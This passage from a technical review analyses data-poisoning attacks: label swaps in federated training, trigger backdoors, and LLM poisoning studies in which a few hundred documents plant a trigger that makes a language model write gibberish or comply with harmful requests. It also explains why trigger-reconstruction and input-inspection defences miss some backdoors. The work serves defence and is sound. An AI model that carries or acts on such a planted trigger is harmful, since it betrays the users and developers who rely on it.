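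The effect of concentrating wrong labels was tested by sorting the images of each class into clusters and giving every image in one cluster the same wrong label. On MNIST, changing 20% of the labels in this way reduced accuracy to about 80%. Accuracy stayed near 100% when the same number of errors was spread randomly over the whole training set. Concentration has a limited effect on a model that does not memorise, because such a model changes its prediction for an input $x$ only if the relabelled share $r(x)$ exceeds one half. Since $r(x)$ averages to $r$ over the class, this can happen for less than a fraction $2r$ of it. Relabelling 5% of a class can therefore change the predictions for less than 10% of it.

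Overlap between the classes lowers the threshold as well. Suppose that, among clean examples similar to $x$, a fraction $c$ belongs to the source class and the rest to the target class. After one-way relabelling, $(1-r)c$ of them carry the source label and $1-c+rc$ the target label. The target label is the more common one when

$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{2c}.$$

For an input that clearly belongs to the source class, $c=1$ and the threshold is 50%. It falls to 37.5% at $c=0.8$ and to 17% at $c=0.6$, so ambiguous inputs change first. When a two-way swap relabels the same share $r$ in each direction, the false labels on target examples offset those on source examples. The gap between the two labels becomes $(1-2r)(2c-1)$, which changes sign at $r=0.5$ however much the classes overlap.

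Tolpegin and colleagues saw source-class accuracy fall when only a small minority of clients relabelled their data. Overlap is one possible reason, but the server's random choice of clients each round may also have contributed.

Training can also give some examples more weight than others. If each relabelled example counts $w$ times as much as an unaltered one, the threshold drops to $1/(1+w)$. The fivefold weighting that Shah and Ghosh gave their relabelled images would lower it to 17% in a classifier.

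*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) reports a much more effective attack than any of this would suggest. The model sorted traffic recordings into six kinds of vehicle, and the attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars. That was 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data, so the share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of this attack. The reported attack success rate averaged 95.7% over three runs. Overlap could in principle explain this, since cars made up 84% of the recordings and $c$ would only have to be below about 0.68 for most trucks.

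Other numbers in the paper make that hard to accept. Losing nearly all the trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme considers a drop of that size smaller than the variation between runs. Relabelling more trucks made no difference. The paper reports 192 relabelled trucks in one run, more than the training set contained. It gives the clean model's attack success rate only as "≈0%". A simpler explanation, though only an inference, is that the clean model already classified most trucks as cars. The result needs independent replication before anyone uses it to set a safe limit.

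### A federated test with sketches

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) ran the clearest test of the relabelled share in federated training, reported in *Federated Art Chase*, which was written for a summer school in October 2026. The task was to sort sketches from the public Quick, Draw! collection into ten categories, including circles, donuts, stars and clouds. They took a network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned all of it on 40,000 sketches, reaching 97.5% test accuracy. They then froze the backbone and used FedAvg to train only the head, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network.

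Each of the ten clients had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, from between seven and ten of the classes. The classes were unevenly distributed, with suns making up 35% of one client's data and smiley faces 39% of another's. To make the clients' data difficult, Perifanis and Pavlidis took at least 5,000 candidate sketches for each class and kept those on which the fine-tuned model had the highest loss. Training ran for 50 rounds, and every client trained the head for one epoch per round. Without an attack, accuracy on the clients' training data rose from 90.3% to 91.5%, and accuracy on a separate set of 5,000 ordinary sketches stayed at about 97.6%.

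In the attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts and otherwise followed the protocol. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the attack success rate on 500 ordinary circles. The table lists the runs by relabelled share.

| Relabelled share of circles | Malicious clients | Their weight in FedAvg | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
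| 2.2% | 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 21.4% | 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 64.3% | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Three malicious clients holding 888 of the 1,381 circles in the training data had a clear effect, while five holding only 296 had none. Ranking these two attacks by the number of malicious clients, or by their total weight in the average, would put them in the wrong order. The background rate of 0.6% is three circles out of 500, and relabelling 2.2% or 21.4% of the circles did not raise that count. When all circles carried the wrong label, the attack success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7.

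Perifanis and Pavlidis also ran a trigger-based backdoor with the same sets of malicious clients. Each malicious client added a small white pattern to 20% of its training sketches, none of them originally labelled as donuts, and relabelled them as donuts. The attack success rate, the fraction of non-donut sketches that the model classified as donuts once they had the pattern, was 0.7% with one malicious client, 21.9% with three, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with ten. The rate rose with the number of altered sketches and showed no threshold. A likely reason is that no honest client had sketches with the pattern, so every training example that contained it carried the target label, whereas in a label swap the honest clients' circles contradict the false labels.

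### Why 64.3% did not flip the whole class

Perifanis and Pavlidis explain their results by noting that FedAvg over a frozen backbone approximately minimises the loss on all the clients' data pooled together, so the head favours "donut" only when most circles carry that label. This fits four of the five runs. At 64.3%, however, most circles carried the label, but the model classified only 63 of the 500 test circles as donuts. They do not explain this result, so the explanations below are inferences from the design of the experiment.

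The test circles were easier than the clients' training circles, which were the sketches hardest for the starting model. The test circles were ordinary, and the starting model had already trained on 403 of the 500. When 64.3% of the clients' circles are relabelled, the loss is lowest when the model gives "donut" a probability of 0.643 on those circles, only just past the point where the prediction changes. That could be enough to change the prediction for an odd-looking circle but not for a typical one. When every circle is relabelled, the loss keeps falling as the model gives "donut" a higher probability, so training keeps changing the head until the predictions for typical circles change too.

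Averaging the clients' updates also differs from training on their pooled data. *Poison to Detect* (2025) analyses label flipping and finds that this difference grows as the clients' data become less alike, and that with very uneven data it matters more than the false labels. The paper does not quantify the effect. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) adds some experimental support. It tested seven types of model, keeping the overall share of flipped labels equal. Some coped better when a few clients flipped many labels, and others when many clients flipped a few. The flips did not target one class.

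In the sketch experiment, the clients' training algorithm may have widened the gap. They used Adam, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a client with few circles can move the parameters for circles almost as far as a client with many. The seven honest clients had 35.7% of the circles but 65.7% of the weight in the average, so their correct labels may have had more influence than their number would suggest. The clients' weight cannot have been the only factor, because then the five malicious clients would have done better than the three.

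Training may also have stopped too soon. The attack success rate was still rising at the end, from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50. At that pace, reaching 50% would have taken about 470 more rounds, so more training would have made a large difference only if the rise had sped up. Stopping early does not always hurt the attacker. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of every MNIST digit as the next one, their randomly initialised network assigned about 19% of the training images to the next digit after one epoch, before it had memorised anything.

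Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. Training the same head on the pooled data, with the same false labels, would show how much the averaging mattered. Measuring the attack success rate on hard circles that the clients had not trained on would show whether the test circles were too easy.

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, with a fixed seed, so there is no estimate of how much the 12.6% would vary. They drew a new set of malicious clients for each run, which means that the relabelled share changed together with the clients that held the false labels. Their results are consistent with a threshold somewhere above 21.4%, but they had no run between that share and 64.3% that could locate it. The attackers made no attempt to adapt to the server's aggregation rule. (Under FLTrust, which the study also tested, the 64.3% attack reached only 0.8%.)

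The frozen backbone is the result's main limitation. A linear head that reaches only 91.5% accuracy on its clean training data has little capacity to memorise false labels, so a relabelled share of 21.4% could have no effect on its predictions. If the clients had trained the whole network until it fitted every label, the experiments by Nakkiran and Bansal suggest that the same share might have caused it to classify about a fifth of the circles as donuts.

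## How label swaps differ from trigger-based backdoors

A label swap usually has to relabel a large share of a class, because the swapped examples must outweigh the source-class examples that still carry correct labels. A trigger-based backdoor may need only a few hundred examples, even in a very large dataset, because almost no clean examples contain the trigger and counteract the poisoned ones. The table compares the basic forms of the two attacks.

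| | Label-swap backdoor | Trigger-based backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters in training | Labels of source-class examples | Usually both inputs and labels |
| What activates the error | Any ordinary source-class input | An input that contains the trigger |
| What the attacker does at test time | Nothing | Puts the trigger into the input |
| Poisoned data needed | More than half the source class to change most predictions; less if the model memorises | Often a small number, depending on the trigger and the training settings |
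| What clean test data show | Lower source-class recall, often with little change in overall accuracy | Usually little or nothing |
| What happens once the poisoning stops | Correctly labelled source examples push against the error | The error can fade, often slowly |

A trigger lets the attacker decide when the error happens, but the attacker has to act each time. At the bank, a thief would have to build the trigger into every payment, perhaps as a particular sequence of amounts. With a label swap, nobody has to do anything after training, and thieves who have never heard of the attack benefit too. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker cannot edit the images from the cars' cameras, and altering the advertisement itself would mean visiting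 hundreds of billboards. If the model had learned the error from the unaltered advertisement, every car using the model would make the mistake without either step.

Anyone with enough source-class examples can find a label swap with a confusion matrix, whereas a trigger leaves much less evidence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed language models with a planted trigger through several stages of training. On ordinary requests for shell commands, the models produced the attacker's output at most 0.02% of the time after the first stage and 0.0% after every later stage. They also performed about as well as clean models on the same task, so their scores did not reveal the backdoor either.

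### Contradicting data

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the attacker wants the error. For a plain label swap, $A$ is the whole source class. For a trigger, it is every input that contains the trigger. Among the training examples in $A$, let $m$ carry the target label and let $h$ keep their correct labels. The relabelled share within $A$ is then

$$r_A = \frac{m}{m+h}.$$

If the model treats all the inputs in $A$ alike, the one-half threshold applies to $r_A$, and the attacker needs $m > h$.

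For a label swap, $h$ counts every source-class example whose label the attacker does not change. If honest data grow tenfold, $h$ grows tenfold and so does the number of false labels the attacker needs. For a trigger, $h$ stays close to zero however much clean data there is, so a few poisoned examples can make up nearly all of $A$.

Even when $h$ is zero, $m$ has a minimum that the formula leaves out. A truck with a small pattern in the corner still looks like a truck, and thousands of clean images teach the model to call it one, so the model needs enough poisoned examples to learn that the pattern overrides everything else in the picture. Estimates of how many have varied widely. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, wrote that backdoor attacks need a relatively large fraction of the training data, such as 10% or 20%.

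Clean data can even help the attacker. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a pixel pattern that made a model classify any image as a bird, the attacker also had to train on 20,000 unaltered images. Without them, the model classified most images as birds whether or not they had the pattern. Training on the clean images did not contradict the trigger, but limited the error to images with the pattern.

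### Does the required number stay constant?

If this explanation is right, adding clean data should not make a trigger much harder to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from large collections of text. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so a model that learned from these documents would write gibberish after the trigger. They trained each of 24 configurations with three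 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity after the trigger, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. The effect was similar across model sizes, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%, a share about 20 times smaller, for the largest.

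Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, gave a similar result. Here the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. According to the curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same measurements.

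These results fit the explanation but do not test it directly, because the extra clean data did not contain the trigger. The fine-tuning data included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, but those requests had no trigger either, so the refusals did not contradict the attack. A direct test would add documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger and measure whether 250 poisoned documents are still enough. The figure of 250 does not apply to label swaps, because a bank that collects more honest data normally also collects more correctly labelled account takeovers, which contradict the swapped labels.

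The number of poisoned examples needed is also constant only under fixed training conditions. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The behaviours they planted were simple, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model they pretrained was far smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Souly and colleagues also say they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

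The triggerless attack on language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is a closer parallel to a label swap. The attacker plants text in public discussions so that a model comes to prefer one named entity to another. Other text about the same entities can contradict the planted text. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favoured entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. The effect grew with the dose, as the explanation predicts, but the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data rose together, so we cannot tell which of the two mattered.

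### Errors on part of a class

An attacker can reduce the amount of contradicting data by targeting only part of a class. Jagielski and colleagues studied this using subpopulations, or groups of similar inputs. They defined these groups by known attributes, such as education level and race, or by clustering images according to a network's internal features. The attacker added $\alpha$ examples with one chosen wrong label for every clean example in the group. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 2, the wrongly labelled examples make up 33%, 50% and 67% of the group's training data.

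On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 (0.5%) produced a 74% error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed similar to that of the clean model. The researchers divided the images into 100 clusters, so the attacker had to compete with a few hundred correctly labelled images in a typical cluster instead of thousands in the whole class.

The attack did less damage in a test that classified faces by gender. On the ten worst-affected subpopulations, the error rate rose by an average of 5.4, 8.6 and 14.4 percentage points at the three values of $\alpha$, with no jump at one half. Only the model's last layer could change, which may have made it hard for the model to treat a small group differently from similar faces. On the worst subpopulation, the error rate rose by 40.0 points at all three values. The identical figures suggest that this group had very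 few test images. Picking the worst group after the test also exaggerates the damage, so the average over ten groups is more reliable.

In *C^2 Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) target a natural concept instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, as a classifier. The attacker scores every training image for a concept such as water and gives the target label to the 1% with the highest scores. In their illustration, the resulting model classifies a duck on water as a boat. Every training image above the cut-off has the target label, so only images below it can contradict the backdoor. Some of those may show a little water and keep their correct labels. Hu and colleagues report high success rates, but their attacker also controls the training process. An attacker who could change only the labels might do worse.

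Bagdasaryan and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). They gave these images only to the attacker, who labelled them as birds, so that no other client's data would contradict the false label. The federation had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. In each experiment, the attacker trained on all but three of the images with the chosen feature, and the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the remaining three.

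A single malicious update, scaled up by the attacker, raised the success rate to almost 100%. Relabelling alone failed in a single round, and over repeated rounds it needed 20% of the clients to match what scaled updates achieved with 1%. Relabelling therefore needs more than a scarcity of contradicting data to succeed in federated training, because the server averages the attacker's update with many others. Jagielski and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure how well the error generalises to green cars as a whole, and three held-out photographs are weak evidence of that.

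*Attack of the Tails* used edge cases, which are inputs so rare that honest clients are unlikely to have them. In the Southwest Airlines experiment, no honest client could contradict the "truck" labels, because CIFAR-10 contains none of that airline's planes. In another task, the attackers took handwritten 7s from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and labelled them as 1s. In a third, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious.

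The same study then gave honest clients some of the edge cases with correct labels. The attackers held 100%, 50% or 10% of the examples, and the honest clients held the rest. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' portion grew, although it remained fairly strong at 50%. This is the most direct evidence that contradicting data weakens the attack, but it is not conclusive, because the attackers also had fewer poisoned examples as that portion grew, which could have weakened the attack on its own.

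### How long the error lasts

In federated training, honest clients keep updating the model after an attacker leaves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed their backdoors for 95 rounds after a single malicious update and found that the green-car error faded faster than the striped-wall error. They suggest that green cars are more like the honest clients' images, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite the error. In a next-word prediction model, backdoors tied to common phrases also tended to disappear sooner than those tied to unusual ones.

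If they are right, a whole-class swap should fade quickly once the attacker leaves, because every honest client with source-class examples trains the model to label them correctly. This is an inference, and it depends on honest clients having such examples. This effect does not help in centralised training while the false labels remain in the dataset, because the model relearns the error each time the developer retrains it.

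A trigger-based backdoor can fade even when no later training data contradicts it. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a model on clean text, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In a fine-tuning experiment that put all the poisoned examples first, later training on 100,000 clean examples, none of which contained the trigger, reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Contradicting data may speed up this forgetting.

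The two attacks should also behave differently under distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, trained a student on clean images using the labels of a teacher with an ordinary trigger-based backdoor. The trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the teacher and 0.2% on the student. The teacher made the error only on images containing the trigger, so its labels for the clean images did not pass the error on. A teacher with a label swap would mislabel ordinary source-class images, so the student would probably learn the same error.

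### Triggers planted through labels alone

An attack that changes only training labels can still need a trigger at test time. FLIP, which Jha and colleagues designed, is an example. With 1,000 of CIFAR-10's labels changed (2%), the model classified 99.4% of truck images as deer after the attacker added a faint wave pattern to them. Small patches in the four corners worked with fewer changes, reaching 95.3% with 300 labels. A trigger of three altered pixels reached only 29.9% with 1,500.

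No training image contains the trigger, so $m$ and $h$ are both zero and the ratio above does not apply to FLIP. FLIP works because the attacker picks labels so that training on them imitates training on images with the trigger. For comparison, Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen source-class images as the target class, which is plain one-way relabelling, and tested the model on images with the trigger. This needed about ten times as many labels. FLIP reached 87.2% with 500 labels, and ten times that number would be every truck in the training set.

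FLIP may still leave traces on clean data. With the wave pattern and 1,500 changed labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. If the whole loss fell on trucks, their recall dropped by about 25 percentage points, close to the 26% of trucks that Dey and Islam counted as mislabelled. Their dog → cat version looks even more like a partial label swap, since 1,416 of the 1,500 changes were to dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". Signs of a partial label swap therefore do not rule out a trigger.

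*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor that works with or without a change to the input. The attacker, who might be a labelling contractor, uses a linear formula to score a small square in the corner of each training image. They then give the target label to every image that scores above a cut-off, whatever the image shows. Some new images score above the cut-off by chance and activate the backdoor, and the attacker can slightly alter any other image to raise its score enough. Images above the cut-off that kept their true labels would weaken the backdoor, so the attacker sets the cut-off to select exactly as many images as they can relabel.

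The term "semantic backdoor" is also ambiguous about whether the attacker must alter the input. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses it for errors tied to natural features, such as green cars. *Beyond Corner Patches* also calls its triggers semantic, but the attacker adds them with an image-editing model, for instance by putting black sunglasses on a person. By the definitions above, this is a trigger-based backdoor even if the sunglasses look natural.

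### Why trigger reconstruction misses a label swap

Some defences look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. A well-known example is Neural Cleanse, which, as Jagielski and colleagues describe it, measures the smallest change that turns inputs into a given target class. In simplified form, the defender searches, for each class $t$, for one change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),t)\big] + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

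where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. The average runs over clean inputs from many classes. If a small patch makes the model classify almost any image as a bird, the search finds a much smaller $\delta$ for birds than for other classes. The result approximates the trigger.

An airplane → bird swap has no trigger patch. The model already classifies airplanes as birds with no change to the image ($\delta = 0$), but frogs, trucks and other images still need a large change. The change needed for a frog may be slightly smaller than before, since making it look like an airplane now also gets it classified as a bird. That would not produce a small pattern that works on every image, so the bird class need not stand out from the others.

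The defender could instead run the search on airplanes alone and find that no change is needed for the model to classify them as birds. But this requires images that the defender knows are airplanes, and a confusion matrix computed on those images would show the same error without a search.

Errors that affect only part of a class are harder to detect with both methods. A car's colour is not a fixed pattern that the defender can add to any image, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse works only on pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of classes. *Attack of the Tails* mathematically constructs a backdoor in such a small region of the input space that gradient-based searches will almost certainly not find it. A confusion matrix would not reveal it either unless the trusted set included inputs from that region.

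Defences that inspect inputs at test time have the same limitation as trigger reconstruction. Souly and colleagues describe some methods that flag unusual inputs, such as text with improbable words, and others that slightly alter each input to try to break any trigger. An account-takeover payment that exploits a label swap need not look unusual for its class, and after a slight alteration it is still an account takeover, which the model has learned to classify as legitimate.

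## What decides the damage in federated training

In federated training, two label swaps that relabel the same share of examples can do very different amounts of harm. The harm also depends on which clients the server selects in each round, how late in training malicious clients take part, and which clients hold the source-class examples. A malicious client can do even more harm if it can alter its update as well as its labels.

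### What a minority of clients can do

Tolpegin and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2020 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The clients' data were IID. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five of the 50 clients, and each trained for one epoch. Most of the results are averages over ten runs, each with a new random choice of malicious clients.

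Overall accuracy can fall by even less than the attacked class's share of the test set would suggest. In the dog → cat attack on CIFAR-10, a clean model recognised about 69% of dogs. With 40% of the clients malicious, the model recognised none, yet overall accuracy fell only 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test set, so losing all 69 points of recall would alone have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall between them. Most of that gain probably went to cats, because a model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for one.

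With 10% of the clients malicious, the losses were much smaller and almost entirely confined to the source class:

| Attack | Test images a clean model confuses this way | Source-class recall | Target-class recall | Other eight classes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | −6.3 points | +1.6 | 0.3 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | −6.2 | +2.3 | 0.2 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | −6.1 | +3.0 | 0.2 |
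| Trouser → dress | 18 | −2.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | −10.0 | +2.4 | 0.1 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −8.9 | +2.6 | 0.2 |

The table shows no consistent link between how often the clean model confuses two classes and how much damage the attack does. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet the two attacks did equal damage. On Fashion-MNIST, the pair with the middle number of such mistakes suffered most. Small gaps between pairs mean little. A second set of results in the same paper, also at a malicious fraction of 10%, gives losses of 10.2, 6.0 and 7.9 points for the three CIFAR-10 pairs. Tolpegin and colleagues also point out that airplane → bird often caused the largest loss at other malicious fractions. At 40% and above that comparison is misleading, because recall for dogs started at only 69%, which limited how far it could fall.

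How often a clean model confuses two classes may matter more for when the damage starts. Trousers, which a clean model rarely mistakes for dresses, lost about 2 points when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious and 40 points when 30% were. Shirts, which it often mistakes for T-shirts, lost 7, 10 and 20 points at the same fractions. This fits the earlier argument that ambiguous inputs change first and clear ones change only near a threshold.

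*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that picks the target class whose features are closest to those of the source class, on the theory that the model will learn that error most easily. This does not necessarily contradict the table, because the attack compares possible targets for one source class, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues changed the source and the target together. An auditor still has reason to check every pair of classes, including dissimilar ones.

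### Why fewer than half the labels were enough

The dog → cat result seems to conflict with the one-half threshold. The data were IID and 40% of the clients were malicious, so about 40% of the dogs were labelled "cat". A model trained on the pooled data should still have favoured "dog".

Part of the answer is that the server never trained on the pooled data. It averaged five clients at a time, and some draws contained more malicious clients than honest ones. With 20 malicious clients among 50, the chance of drawing at least three in a round is

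$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}\binom{30}{2}+\binom{20}{4}\binom{30}{1}+\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{495{,}900+145{,}350+15{,}504}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 31\%.$$

In those rounds, most of the dogs in training carried the false label. The same calculation for other numbers of malicious clients gives this comparison with the measured losses:

| Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with a majority | Fall in dog recall |
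|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 19% | 0% | 3.2 points |
| 5 of 50 | 42% | 0.5% | 7.9 |
| 10 of 50 | 69% | 4.8% | 25.4 |
| 15 of 50 | 85% | 15% | 49.5 |
| 20 of 50 | 93% | 31% | 69.2 |
| 25 of 50 | 97% | 50% | 69.2 |

Rounds with a malicious majority explain only some of the damage. With 20 malicious clients, dog recall averaged 0% over ten runs, so it must have been at or near zero at the end of every run. If recall collapsed only in rounds with a malicious majority, all ten runs would have had to end on such a round, which has a chance of about 8 in a million. The damage must also carry over from one round to the next, or arise in rounds where malicious clients are a minority.

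The gradient suggests how a minority can move the model so far. Let $p_s$ be the model's probability for the source class on one source-class example. As Perifanis and Pavlidis set out when they derive the gradients of a classifier's final layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's output score is

$$p_s - 1 \ \text{ if the label is } s, \qquad p_s \ \text{ if it is any other class.}$$

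If the model is right and fairly confident, with $p_s = 0.9$, a correct label pushes the score up with a force of 0.1 and a false label pushes it down with a force of 0.9, so one false label cancels nine correct ones. The false label's advantage shrinks as $p_s$ falls. When 40% of the labels are false, the forces balance at $p_s = 0.6$, where the prediction is still "dog". This helps explain why recall drops quickly, but not why it reaches zero. The resemblance between dogs and cats lowers the threshold for misclassifying some images. Local training may account for more of the loss, since each client takes many steps before the server averages.

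Comparison with the sketch experiment also suggests that client sampling affects the damage. Perifanis and Pavlidis used all ten clients in every round, and relabelling 21.4% of the circles had no effect. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, relabelling about 20% of the dogs reduced recall by 25 points. Sampling is not the only difference, because Perifanis and Pavlidis also froze most of the network and started from an accurate model. Repeating the dog → cat attack with all 50 clients in every round would test the effect of sampling directly.

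### Timing and recovery

Tolpegin and colleagues also ran the attack with malicious clients present either only before round 75 or only from round 75 onwards. After early poisoning, source-class recall recovered quickly and ended at about a clean model's level, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 extra rounds. This supports the expectation that honest clients' correct labels overwrite a whole-class swap once the attacker leaves.

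When the poisoning comes late in training, the damage depends heavily on which clients take part in the last round. If at least one of them was malicious, final source-class recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if none were. The gap ranged from 9 points for airplanes to 38 points for coats, whose recall was 51.5% with a malicious client in the last round and 89.6% without one.

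By default, five of the 50 clients are malicious. At least one of them takes part in 42% of final rounds, and five out of six of those rounds include exactly one. In a round with exactly one, only about a fifth of the coats have a false label, so a loss of 38 points is another sign that the one-half threshold underestimates the damage a single round can do.

Source-class recall also swung sharply during training. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the number of malicious clients among the five rose by three or four from one round to the next, and it rose by similar amounts when the number dropped again. A server that tests only the final model could happen to measure recall when it is high or when it is low. It would do better to record every class's recall over many rounds and look for a class whose recall swings much more than the others'.

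An attacker may be able to influence which clients are drawn. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are plugged in and on Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by fixing the probability that each client drawn would be malicious. At a probability of 0.6, five malicious clients out of 50 form a majority in 68% of rounds, compared with 0.5% under random drawing. When at least 10% of clients were malicious and the attacker had this control over availability, source-class recall fell by more than 20 points. The share of malicious clients among participants is therefore a better guide to the risk than their share among all registered clients.

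Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, report the same effect of timing on CIFAR-10. Later training corrected the error when poisoning took place only in the first 120 of 200 rounds, but poisoning in the last 60 damaged the final model. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something else. They also measured the updates and found that honest clients' updates shrink as the model converges while poisoned ones stay about the same size, so the poisoned updates make up more of the average late in training.

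The two studies disagree about how quickly the model recovers. Tolpegin and colleagues saw recall return to normal as soon as the server drew fewer malicious clients, while Wei and colleagues found the effect could last for 30 to 50 rounds. A likely reason is the high share of malicious updates in the timing experiments by Wei and colleagues, where malicious clients sent 60% to 90% of the updates the server collected during the attack. The studies share an author and use similar methods, so they are not fully independent evidence. Someone who has just removed a malicious client should keep testing the source class for at least 50 rounds in case recovery is slow.

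### Uneven data, local training and model type

When clients' data differ, random drawing can produce rounds in which every source-class example has a false label. Suppose 15 of 50 clients have source-class examples in equal numbers, and five of those 15 are malicious. Across all clients, one third of the source-class examples are relabelled, well below one half. If the server draws five clients at random, 16% of rounds will include a malicious client but no honest client with source-class examples. With IID data and the same five malicious clients, this happens only if the server draws all five at once, about once in two million rounds.

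Uneven data also make the honest clients' updates less alike. In their survey of how data affect federated training, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) explain that skewed labels and small local datasets make clients' updates diverge, which can slow training or make it unstable. They also warn that results on MNIST may not carry over to harder images, because MNIST's classes are balanced and easy to tell apart.

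The number of local epochs should matter too, with more epochs favouring the attacker. After a single gradient step, averaging the clients' updates gives the same result as one step on their pooled data. With more steps, an honest client that already classifies the source class correctly changes its model little, while a malicious client's model keeps changing until it fits the false labels. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here varied only the number of local epochs.

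Two attacks with the same relabelled share can distribute the false labels differently. If 40% of the clients relabel all their source-class examples, they will sometimes form a majority in a round, as in the dog → cat attack. If every client relabels 40% of its source-class examples, the relabelled share is about 40% in every round and never reaches half. So when the server draws only a few clients at a time, concentrating the false labels in some clients should be more dangerous than spreading them across all clients.

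The experimental results are mixed, and the experiments did not test label swaps directly. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* varied both the fraction of malicious clients and the fraction of labels each one flipped, from 10% to 100%. The overall share of false labels is the product of the two, so 20% of clients flipping 40% of their labels gives the same share as 40% flipping 20%. A few clients flipping many labels did more damage to logistic regression. Many clients flipping fewer labels each did more damage to a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and, to a lesser degree, to a convolutional network. A support vector classifier was about equally vulnerable to both.

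These differences are not a sound basis for choosing a model. The study used only MNIST, trained the models for ten rounds, and measured overall accuracy under untargeted flips. Some of the models also performed poorly in federated training without an attack. The random forest's test accuracy, for example, was 84% with ten clients and 71% with 100. Tolpegin and colleagues found CIFAR-10 more vulnerable than Fashion-MNIST, but they used a different network for each dataset, so either the data or the network could be the cause.

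### Clients that also alter their updates

A client that only changes labels has to send whatever update its training produces. If it can also tamper with the training software, it can multiply that update by a factor $\gamma$ before sending it. Under FedAvg, the next model is then

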